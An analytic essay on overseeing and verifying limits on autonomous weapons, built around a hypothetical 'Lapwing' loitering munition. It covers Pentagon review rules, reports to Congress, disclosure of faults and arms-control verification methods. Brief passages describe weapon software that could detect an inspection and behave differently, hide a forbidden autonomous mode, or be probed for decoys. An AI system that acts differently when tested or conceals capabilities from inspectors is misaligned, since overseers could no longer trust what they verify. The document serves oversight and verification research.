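The Pentagon's rules on senior approval are in DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence bill (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), explains that the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. Before troops use it, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with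 the under secretary for acquisition.

The 2023 version of the directive still appears to be in force. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defence 90 days to update it and required him to review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September. In late July, Just Security described the update as pending, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published one since.

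Before 2023, officials with a weapon to submit for review did not necessarily know whom to approach, Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The revision gave them a procedure and made clear that reviewers should look for evidence that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. A reviewer who applied this seriously to the Lapwing would ask whether anyone had tested it in winter and with decoys.

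But some weapons never reach these reviewers. The directive exempts certain weapons that defend bases or vehicles against incoming attacks while an operator supervises, so a Patriot battery guarding an air base would probably not need senior approval. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones, and asked the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its waivers. The reviewers all answer to the secretary who wants the weapon, or are close to him in the chain of command, which could put pressure on them to approve it. In his AI strategy of January 2026, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Hegseth asks the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

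### Reports to Congress

Congress has responded by asking for more information each year. As Basumallik and colleagues recount, the defence act for fiscal year 2024 required the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act added yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. Section 1061 of the 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to notify the committees within 30 days of waiving a review. The notice must describe the weapon, explain the waiver and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified but can include a classified annex.

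Legislators would learn much more from such a notice than an enemy would. It might reveal that the army had rushed the Lapwing into service, but it would not need to mention the sun. However, if new weapons in Ukraine are most effective for about two weeks, a committee could learn of a waiver only after the most intense period of use. Basumallik and colleagues also found that the department doesn't have to tell the committees when it extends a waiver. An army could obtain a six-month waiver for the Lapwing, then renew it for three years without anyone having to update the committee.

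The drafts of the 2027 act would go further. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require a new version of the directive, then reports every six months until the end of 2032. The reports would list each system reviewed and whether the department had approved, restricted or suspended it. A committee that saw "restricted" beside the Lapwing's name would know to ask for a closed briefing. The Senate draft would write the senior review into law and require weapons to record how they selected their targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). After a strike on a tractor, this would help investigators if the records survived the explosion or the munition had transmitted them in time. The draft did not settle whether officials could still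 waive the review.

For the most sensitive special access programmes, the secretary can limit certain details to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee in Congress. These members rarely have time to study a neural network's test data, and they may not be able to show it to staff who could study it.

Overseers who know about a problem may also be unable to correct it. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, knew that the government was using a secret reading of the Patriot Act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Most of his colleagues supported the programme, and he could not appeal to voters. He could only warn the Senate that when people found out, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". The public found out two years later, when a contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked the documents.

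He could have read the secret out in the chamber, since the Constitution protects what members say in debate. Senator Mike Gravel did something similar in 1971, when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record of a subcommittee. The Supreme Court later confirmed that prosecutors could not charge him for it. But this is a poor way to raise an unrepaired fault in a weapon, because it also informs the enemy. It would be better if a dissenting member could require the Pentagon to answer a question in writing by a fixed date, with copies to both parties.

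All of this works only if the Pentagon cooperates, and its relations with Congress are bad. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between the two.

### Auditors and inspectors general

Auditors at the GAO have more time than legislators and can compare programmes. They can put secret findings in a restricted report and publish the rest, as they did when they described hackable weapons without naming them. But the Pentagon can use the security check before publication to hold back a report, as it did with the F-35 report in August 2026. The GAO could still give its findings to Congress, but voters could not read them.

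The inspector general works inside the department but reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. In a 2020 audit, the office reported publicly that some military organisations and contractors were not properly protecting the data behind their AI projects, with failings as basic as weak passwords. For the Lapwing, an inspector could search the files of past strikes for destroyed "vehicles" that were really tractors, which nobody else in the chain has much reason to do.

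The defense secretary can stop an inspector general's audit that touches sensitive operations or intelligence, but he has to tell Congress. The president can dismiss the inspector general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors, so their successors have reason to fear the same treatment.

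### The British arrangement

Britain has put less of this into law. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its detailed internal rules for AI. Under these rules, each part of the ministry names a senior officer responsible for using AI properly. The House of Commons Defence Committee questions ministers, and the National Audit Office examines spending. No British statute gives Parliament an equivalent of the yearly American report on approved autonomous weapons. In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee on these weapons asked the government to put Parliament at the centre of decisions about them, and noted that Parliament needs information about the weapons to supervise them.

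A later case shows the risk, though it did not involve weapons. In February 2022 a British official accidentally sent out a list of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many of whom the Taliban might have wanted to kill. When the Ministry of Defence discovered the leak in 2023, it obtained a court order that barred anyone from revealing the leak or the order until July 2025. During that time, ministers did not tell the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members are allowed to read highly classified material. The need to keep the list from the Taliban did not justify keeping the leak from a committee that already handled more sensitive secrets.

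A minister determined to stay silent could still have done so under a written duty to report within 30 days, but would have broken the law. The American arrangement is better in this respect because checks matter most when ministers withhold information, though the British one may work as well with candid ministers.

### Outsiders who find flaws

The Pentagon also invites outsiders to look for flaws. In 2016 it ran its first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, which paid hackers for each genuine flaw they found in a few of its public websites. More than 1,400 people registered. They found 138 flaws and earned about $75,000 in total, far less than a conventional security review would probably have cost. Later that year the department adopted a standing vulnerability disclosure policy. Anyone who follows the rules can now report a flaw in its public systems without fear of prosecution, though they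 receive no reward. By March 2024 the department had received 50,000 reports.

Weapons are different because strangers cannot reach them over the internet. In 2019 the Air Force gave seven vetted hackers physical access to a device that collects data from the F-15 fighter's cameras and sensors. The Washington Post reported that they found serious flaws, including some that the Air Force had tried and failed to fix after the same team's earlier test. An army could test the Lapwing the same way by giving a vetted team ten munitions without warheads, a field with some tractors, and a whole winter, since the team would need time outdoors more than computer skills.

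There is some evidence that the method suits AI. In a Pentagon exercise on chatbots for military medicine, more than 200 clinicians and analysts reported over 800 possible flaws and biases. They knew medicine, so they tried things that programmers would not have thought of. A similar test of the Lapwing would include a few farmers.

Under the disclosure policy, a researcher may not publish anything about a flaw until the department gives written permission, and the department has no deadline for deciding. Researchers commonly give companies about 90 days before publishing. John Locker, who went to a magazine after months of private warnings about the open drone video, would have an official contact today, but he would lose the policy's protection if he gave up waiting and went to the press. An automatic right to publish after 90 days would be reckless for a weapon that soldiers are using,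 but it would not be reckless to give researchers an automatic right to take the matter to the inspector general or a committee.

Export law restricts outsiders further. American rules treat technical data about weapons much like the weapons themselves, and showing the data to a foreign student in an American laboratory can count as an export. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a physics professor in Tennessee, partly because he had let Chinese and Iranian graduate students work with data from an Air Force drone project. He was sentenced to four years in prison. The rules generally exempt basic university research meant for publication. A study of how low sun affects vehicle recognition should therefore be exempt, but a paper about the Lapwing's own software might not be.

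Secrecy law is harsher for insiders. An engineer who gives a newspaper the memo about tractors could face charges under the Espionage Act of 1917, and American courts do not let defendants argue that a leak served the public. She can lawfully take the memo to an inspector general or, by the proper route, to Congress, but she has no lawful way to go further if they do nothing.

### A board that decides what to reveal

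When an American agency discovers a flaw in ordinary software, it can tell the maker, who will repair it, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. The government chooses through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under a charter published in 2017. The agency submits the flaw to a board drawn from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Homeland Security and the CIA. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. Its default is to tell the maker. Members try to reach consensus and vote if they can't. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must review that decision every year.

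The process has weaknesses. Its secretariat is run by the National Security Agency, which has an obvious interest in keeping flaws secret. Agreements with foreign partners or companies can keep a flaw out of the process. Outsiders can hardly judge the results. An official report for fiscal year 2023 gave the number of flaws the government had disclosed (39) but not the number it had kept secret.

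An army's choice about its own munition is different, because the army gains nothing by hiding the light fault from the Lapwing's maker. It has to decide which of many audiences to tell, and revisit that decision as the enemy learns and the repair advances. A similar board could still help. It would include someone who speaks for the soldiers using the weapon, someone whose job covers civilian harm and someone from an agency that did not buy the weapon. For each fault, the board would decide who needs to know what, and reconsider at least once a year. Once a month might be better during a war, when armies adapt quickly. The yearly review is the part most worth copying, since without it a secret tends to last simply because nobody has to decide whether to keep it.

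### The reporting programme in the 2027 defence bill

A board can't assess a flaw until someone reports it. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's draft would create a single programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities throughout the Pentagon. Its definition of an incident includes unintended harm, operation outside approved limits, a serious loss of performance in realistic conditions, and near misses. It defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness or "systemic issue" that could affect a mission, compromise a system or create a safety risk. If a Lapwing hit a tractor, the strike would be an incident, and the underlying weakness that led to repeated strikes of this kind would be a vulnerability.

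Soldiers, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could report problems in good faith, and the department could not punish them for the report alone. An official would collect the reports, look for trends and sort the problems by whether they need a department-wide, programme-level or local response. Each year from 2027 to 2031, Congress would receive an unclassified report on the number of cases, the main trends and the corrections made, with a classified annex if necessary. This level of detail is sensible and close to that of the GAO's report without names.

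The draft is weaker when applied to the Lapwing. It requires a written correction plan, and proof that the correction works before anyone continues to use the system, only when a problem needs a department-wide response. A fault confined to one munition would probably go to its programme, and the official would only coordinate whatever response the department thought appropriate. The general whose career depends on the Lapwing could accept that. However, if several weapons used the same image-recognition model, someone could argue that a fault in it belongs in the stricter category.

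The draft does not protect reports from independent researchers. Its central collection of reports would also be an attractive target for spies, since it would describe the faults of every AI system the department owns. The draft requires the secretary to protect this information but lets him choose how. He could at least keep the instructions for reproducing each fault in the separate programmes and give the central office only the type of fault and the conditions in which it occurs.

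The proposal was still under consideration in the summer, when MeriTalk listed it among the provisions of the House committee's bill and the Senate committee wanted a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House and Senate each released a version of the final bill on 8 December 2026, with differences remaining. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation, including money to keep the government open, while the House was moving it separately. Neither chamber had passed a final text, so the reporting programme was still undecided and the Pentagon had no legal duty to set it up.

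### When the supplier objects

A supplier may know more about a model's weaknesses than the army that buys it. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fell out with the Pentagon over how the military could use them. Anthropic would not allow some uses, including fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability.

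The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman said it did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how the military makes operational decisions. It could also cite Directive 3000.09, under which its own officials judge whether a weapon is reliable. When they failed to agree, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

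Both sides had a reasonable point about reliability. Anthropic had tested its models more than anyone else had, and a maker that believes its product will fail should say so. But the company could not see everything the military planned to do, and elected governments have good reason not to let suppliers decide which weapons they may build. Independent tests could have narrowed the disagreement, because measurements can partly settle whether a model is reliable enough for a particular job. Neither side gave error rates in its public statements.

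Amodei's statement was harmless as a disclosure because it named a kind of problem and a class of systems, which is too general to help someone design a decoy. It was still useful to legislators, who could now ask the Pentagon for its evidence. It has little bearing on the Lapwing, whose small image-recognition program is very different from a large language model.

The Pentagon's response may have discouraged other suppliers from voicing doubts. Section 1501 would have done little to protect Anthropic, because it covers good-faith reports of incidents and vulnerabilities, and Anthropic was refusing contract terms. Other proposals would require suppliers to report. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes one from October that would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors. Another bill in the U.S. Congress, S. 4656, covers contractors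 that develop or provide a "frontier" model to the department. Such a rule would probably not cover a small company that makes the Lapwing's target-recognition system, although that system's errors kill people more directly than a chatbot's do.

### A tiered scheme for the Lapwing

Suppose the army's testers confirm the light fault on 1 November, as winter begins, and the repair will take a year. The army could tell different people different things, as this table shows.

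| Audience | What the army tells them | When |
|---|---|---|
| Operators and commanders | Do not launch over farmland within two hours of sunrise or sunset | 2 November |
| The maker's repair team | Everything, including the test pictures and the decoy recipe | 2 November |
| Legal and safety reviewers | The conditions, the error rate in each kind of light and what nobody has tested | By 8 November |
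| Allies that own Lapwings | The launch rule, then the conditions for their own reviewers | 2 November and 15 November |
| The legislature's defence committee | The Lapwing's name, the kind of fault, past strikes that may have hit tractors, and the repair date | By 1 December, then every six months |
| The public, during the repair | One munition is under restriction because of a targeting fault | In the next half-yearly report |
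| The public, afterwards | The fault, its conditions, the harm it did and how long the repair took, but not the recipe | Once the army and its allies have repaired or scrapped every munition |

The launch rule specifies a number because the warning that reached Dhahran lacked one. It also covers more time than the fault requires. If the fault disappears an hour after sunrise, a two-hour rule protects the farmers against errors in the tests and reveals a little less to anyone who captures the manual. Operators can obey the rule without knowing about tractors, but their commanders should know that breaking it endangers civilians, or they will break it when a good target appears at dusk.

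The reviewers come before the legislators because they may decide that the launch rule is not enough. If the error rate at noon is also uncertain, they can ground the Lapwing until someone has tested it. The allies get the rule on the same day as the army's own operators because their farmers are in equal danger. If one ally is known for leaking, the army can still give it the rule but invite its reviewers to read the test results in person, without taking copies.

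The farmers still get less than they would want. During the repair, the army can warn them to stay out of certain valleys for whole days. It can also pay families for past strikes without explaining the cause. The last row needs a time limit, because a repair that never ends would postpone it forever. After three years, for example, a board that includes people from outside the programme should have to decide again whether to publish, even if the munitions are not ready.

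Overseers may be captured, which means they come to serve the programme they are supposed to check. Suppose three overseers each have a 30% chance of burying a report about the Lapwing. If they act independently, the chance that all three bury it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If one minister appoints all three and makes his wishes clear, that chance may be close to 30%. Sending the report to people with different employers and interests therefore matters more than adding a fourth overseer with the same employer. The testers should send it to the inspector general and to both parties on the committee at the same time, without asking the programme's permission. The chair should never be the only recipient, because Congressman May, who took bribes from makers of faulty shells, chaired his committee.

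Missed deadlines should also have automatic consequences. If the repair is six months late, the committee gets the full test results in closed session. If it is a year late, the public report adds that the restricted munition's repair is overdue. Both steps embarrass the people responsible without revealing the conditions to the enemy.

An official could defeat the scheme from the start by overclassifying the memo, putting all of it into a special access programme that the reviewers cannot enter. Officials rarely get into trouble for classifying too much. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said that about three quarters of the secret material he read should not have been secret. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that the Pentagon complained of "dysfunction" from outdated classification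 procedures in a memo on the pilot.

Intelligence agencies partly solve this problem by putting a less sensitive version of a secret report below a line, so that readers can tear it off and pass it on. The Lapwing's testers could write every version in the table on the day they confirm the fault, when they know best which details matter. AI could do much of this drafting. But if developers train it on past decisions by people who classified too much, it will probably also classify too much, and do so faster.

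**Leaks.** The more people know something, the sooner it gets out. If each reader independently has a chance *p* of leaking it within a year, the chance that at least one of *n* readers does so is:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person has an assumed 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 4% with 40 reviewers and legislators. It rises to 55% if reviewers in 20 allied countries bring the number to 800, and it is 95% with 3,000 operators. The army should therefore write the operators' rule as if the enemy will read it within a year, and consider carefully which allies need the conditions in writing.

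Security clearance does not prevent leaks. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, turned out to have posted hundreds of secret documents in an online chat group. One described how Russian jamming was making American guided bombs miss their targets in Ukraine. Teixeira had no role in overseeing those bombs. Armies already give secrets to many people who operate and maintain their computers, so a few dozen overseers add little to the risk of a leak.

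The scheme also needs a plan for leaks. Once the light fault is on the internet, the army gains almost nothing by keeping the conditions that cause it secret. It should ground the Lapwing near farms and tell farmers the same day exactly when to keep their tractors indoors.

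## Can rival states verify limits on autonomous weapons without exposing their weak points?

Senators and auditors can safely read about the Lapwing's faults because they don't expect to fight it. A rival state might have to fight it, and under a treaty on autonomous weapons that state would also check whether the army was complying. Suppose the army and its rival agree that a human operator must approve every target. Both keep their loitering munitions but promise to switch off the software that lets them attack without approval. The rival then asks for proof, and almost any evidence that would convince it might also reveal the Lapwing's problems with tractors, decoys and low sun.

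### Transparency against security

Verification is how one state checks that another is keeping an agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer a general theory of why it so often fails. Two rivals could negotiate the outcome that an arms race would eventually give them and save the cost of the race, yet they rarely do. Fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman think states refuse such inspections because the inspectors would also see things that could help a rival win a war.

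In their model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. If we leave out the discount they apply to future gains, the watched state will keep its promise when:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ (lambda) is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ (tau) is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which is the most the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what a state gains by cheating successfully, and k is what the attempt costs. The left side is the cheating state's expected loss, because it forfeits the reward if it is caught or if the new weapon works, since everyone then knows about the weapon. The right side is the expected profit from cheating.

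Suppose S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. If secret arming has a 10% chance of success, a state has no incentive to cheat as long as the chance of detection is at least 11%. If a quicker technology raises the chance of success to 30%, the chance of detection has to be at least 71%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum chance of detection the transparency requirement. Sometimes spies and satellites can meet it without help from the watched state. Otherwise, the watched state has to let inspectors in.

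Inspection also has an upper limit, called the security requirement. If the inspectors learn so much that their government would do better by attacking or building up its forces than by keeping the deal, the watched state will not let them in. If the army can safely allow only enough access for a 40% detection rate, it can make a deal on the slower technology, where 11% is enough, but not on the quicker one, where no level of access is both convincing and safe.

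Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that a state that has armed successfully will reveal it to bargain from strength. This assumption fits autonomous weapons poorly, because a hidden software mode may be more useful as a surprise. If successful arming also stayed secret unless monitors found it, the detection rates in this example would rise to 20% and 80%.

### What happened in earlier negotiations

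Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies and newspapers could hardly miss the work. They failed to limit aircraft and armies. Factories could switch from making airliners to making bombers, so a treaty would have needed inspectors, and Britain, like the Lapwing's owner, had a weakness to protect. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some British stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know.

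In Iraq in the 1990s, inspectors looking for banned weapons needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that concealed his weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the same office ran his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. He kept obstructing inspectors after he had suspended the programmes, and American officials took this as evidence of guilt.

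The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles is the most encouraging case. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories. The two sides settled on narrower access and on instruments that each revealed a single fact. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes one such instrument, which counted neutrons. It let inspectors distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried a different warhead.

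These cases are good evidence that governments worried about what inspectors would see, but weaker evidence for Coe and Vaynman's claim that the United States would not have invaded Iraq without this problem, since Washington also wanted Saddam gone. Politics can matter as much as secrets. In her 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by unrest can make rivals more willing to agree.

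### Why software is harder to inspect

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, explain that a permitted weapon may differ very little from a banned one. A weapon that waits for an operator's approval may already find, track and rank targets by itself. Removing the operator could then be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". An inspector who approves a Lapwing can't know what software the army will install the next day, and the army could hide the forbidden version until a war starts. This corresponds to a very high λ in the model.

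Inspecting the code is about the most revealing way to verify limits on autonomous weapons, and it still would not be convincing. Gubrud and Altmann consider it virtually impossible to prove that software contains no autonomous option. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, adds that even clearly written programs are hard to interpret, and that a state could deliberately obscure or encrypt its own. Inspection would also give a rival access to the Lapwing's image-recognition model. With a copy, inspectors could search for patterns that fool it or run it on thousands of winter photographs until they found its weakness with tractors.

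Fujimoto and Benz see a more basic difference from nuclear weapons, where experts can check a physical measurement against an objective standard. Nobody has an equivalent way to measure harmful behaviour in an AI system, and the methods for explaining neural networks don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

Good design could help a little. Coe and Vaynman point out that inspections are most dangerous when the item being limited sits beside other secrets. In the Lapwing, one computer might both recognise targets and control the warhead. The army could move the approval check to a simple, separate circuit that keeps the warhead safe until an operator sends a coded signal. Inspectors could then examine the circuit without seeing the model, but they still could not be sure that the army had no spare munitions without the circuit.

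### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking each attack afterwards instead of searching for a forbidden mode. Each time an operator approved a target, the army would save a record of the moments leading up to the command. The record would include what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The army would keep the record itself, while a tamper-proof "glass box" on the console, so called because its design is public, would store only a time stamp and a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the record. An international organisation would collect the hashes during inspections.

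A second box on the weapon logs each firing and receives the console's code by radio, which links the weapon to that operator. If someone later suspects that a strike had no human approval, the organisation asks for the record and recalculates the hash. If even one bit of the record has changed, the codes will not match. Gubrud suggests that the organisation could also open a quota of randomly chosen records.

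Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the army commits itself to a record without showing it. In a toy version, the record is 1 if an operator approved the target and 0 if not, followed by a random four-digit number. The army makes the seal by squaring the resulting number, dividing by 9,991 and keeping the remainder.

| Record | As a number | Seal |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, with random number 4827 | 14827 | 7956 |
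| The same record, altered to "not approved" | 04827 | 917 |
| Not approved, with random number 5155 | 05155 | 7956 |

The inspectors receive the seal 7956 on the day of the attack. If the army later changes the first digit of the record, the seal becomes 917 and the inspectors notice. Without the random number, there would be only two possible seals, and the inspectors could work out the record by comparing them. The last row shows why nobody should use this toy version in practice. An army that had attacked without approval could record 05155, hand over 7956 and later produce 14827, which has the same seal. With a modern hash such as SHA-256, finding two records with the same seal would take about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

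A matching seal proves that the army has not altered the record since the attack. It doesn't prove that the record was accurate when it was made, or that the operator exercised any judgement. An operator who approves everything the software highlights leaves a perfect record, although the video might show that each decision took half a second.

The scheme reveals very little until someone questions an attack. Gubrud and Altmann expected a thief who stole the organisation's database to find only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but an enemy could learn more from the time stamps. If the army forbids Lapwing launches within two hours of sunrise and sunset, a list of launch times will show the gap, and an enemy may guess that light is the problem. The boxes could prevent this by checking the order of events themselves and giving inspectors only the date.

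An army could defeat the scheme by keeping unregistered weapons without boxes. It could also claim to have lost a record in battle. Some of these losses would be real, since a loitering munition destroys its own box when it explodes. Jamming, one of the main reasons armies want autonomy, can stop the code from reaching the weapon. Gubrud and Altmann called their proposal a conceptual sketch, and no treaty has adopted it.

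### Methods from warhead inspections

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, because a measurement good enough to identify a warhead may also reveal how to build one. An information barrier is a machine that takes the secret measurement and displays only the answer, usually as a red or green light. Britain and Norway have built and tested prototypes together since 2007, using a harmless radioactive source in place of a warhead. No treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to confirm that a warhead is real.

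Both sides have to trust the machine. The host worries that it secretly stores the measurement, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show a pass. One remedy is to build several identical machines and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

Zero-knowledge methods reduce the need for that trust, because the secret never appears in the result. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes one. The host first adds a secret number of counts to each detector, and inspectors then send neutrons through an object onto the detectors. If a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one spot, the host adds 700 there, for a total of 1,000. The host does this at every spot, so a real warhead produces 1,000 everywhere and reveals nothing about its shape. A fake that let 450 through at that first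 spot would produce 1,150 there.

The host could hide the fake by adding 550 instead. To prevent this, the inspectors require the host to prepare two sets of detectors, and they choose at random which set to use on a warhead they already trust and which to use on the one in question. If the sets differ, the inspectors have an even chance of exposing the fraud in each round, so a cheating host would get through ten rounds about once in 1,000 attempts. The method is still confined to the laboratory, where in 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston used it to distinguish between different arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes.

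Either idea could work on a copy of the Lapwing's software. Inspectors could run the software on 10,000 recorded scenes in a sealed computer, without giving it an operator's approval, and a green light would mean that it had never tried to attack. Cryptography can remove the need to trust the sealed computer. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved that a language model with 13 billion parameters had computed a given answer, without revealing the parameters. The proof took less than 15 minutes to produce, and the Lapwing's model would be far smaller.

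The proof would cover only that copy of the software in those scenes, and the munitions in the depot might run different software. Software can also detect a test and behave differently during it. In 2015, after deceiving regulators for years, Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars had done this during emissions tests. The answers can also reveal weaknesses. If the inspectors could choose the scenes and ask which vehicles the software recognised, they could find the light fault without seeing the code. The treaty would have to fix the scenes in advance and limit the answer to whether the weapon tried to attack.

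### Proposals for large AI systems

Much of the newer work on verifying AI agreements concerns data centres. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered rules on developing and running models that need thousands of advanced chips. They described six fairly independent methods of checking compliance. Some use security features inside the chips or monitoring devices attached to them. The others depend on people, such as protected whistleblowers. Together, these methods could show what kind of work a data centre was doing without exposing the model. Hidden chips or tampered monitors could defeat any one method, so they proposed using several. Many of the devices did not exist yet, and nobody had thoroughly tested the rest against a determined state.

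This would do little about the Lapwing, because an engineer could train its model on a few ordinary chips. It could matter more for large models that coordinate many weapons. Whistleblowing transfers best to autonomous weapons, because an engineer who installs a forbidden update knows exactly what it does, although she would risk prison by reporting it to a rival state.

Fujimoto and Benz conclude that arms control is not ready for military AI and want AI researchers to help lead work on new verification tools. They also discuss a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance. The plan requires no consent from the rival, but it depends on good spying and exploitable flaws. A state that expected sabotage would have even more reason to hide its weaknesses.

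### Measures that reveal less

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for formal AI arms control and point to confidence-building measures in the meantime. These aim to reduce the risk of war through openness and cooperation without limiting anyone's weapons. *AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) collects many of them, including talks between militaries, common testing standards, areas closed to autonomous weapons and an agreement on incidents involving them. The table applies some of these measures to the Lapwing and adds notices of exercises.

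| Measure | What the army tells its rival | What the rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test standards | It tests every such weapon in all four seasons and against decoys | The army takes these problems seriously, as any competent army would |
| Notice of an exercise | The date, the area and the number of munitions | When to watch, and perhaps which season worries the army |
| Closed areas | No Lapwing will fly within 20 kilometres of the border | Where its vehicles are safe from Lapwings |
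| Incident hotline | A Lapwing has crossed the border by mistake | That something failed, but not what |

None of these would prove that an operator approves every target. A promise to follow the test standard is also the easiest to break, but the standard is still worth sharing because a rival that adopted it might find and repair similar faults in its own weapons, making accidents less likely for everyone.

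Horowitz and Scharre modelled their proposed incidents agreement on one that the American and Soviet navies signed in 1972. The navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships and to give warning of dangerous exercises, and their officers met every year to discuss complaints. The 1972 agreement needed no inspectors because each captain could see what the other ship was doing. An agreement on autonomous weapons could similarly cover how close the weapons may come to foreign forces and how they should respond to a warning, since both sides could observe this behaviour without knowing anything about the software.

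These measures depend on a minimum of goodwill. World Politics Review's *The Decline of Security Transparency Is Making the World Less Safe* describes a sharp decline in the arrangements for military openness that states created after the Cold War. Hotlines also work only if both sides are willing to talk. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

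### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China agreed on a few such measures in 2026. On 24 September, while Xi Jinping was in Washington on a state visit, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Officials from both countries had also met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the outcomes, including a continuing AI dialogue, with the next round due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

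The Associated Press story in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called none of this a major breakthrough, but reported that some experts valued the working groups because they could stop problems from escalating. The incident channel is the step most relevant to verification. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly when something goes seriously wrong with one of its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear whether the channel would cover a stray munition or only incidents involving large AI models.

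Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent described an understanding that no "major military operation" should begin "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work.

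The Lapwing would probably need no changes to comply with Bessent's wording. One strike on a vehicle is hardly a major operation, and an officer who orders the launch is "involved" even if the software picks the target. The two governments have announced no way to verify the understanding. They give up very little under it, which may be why they could agree to it while competing over AI chips. But it gives them a shared principle that later talks could make more specific, for instance by defining a major operation or requiring each side to keep sealed records.

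### Limiting what others can see and count

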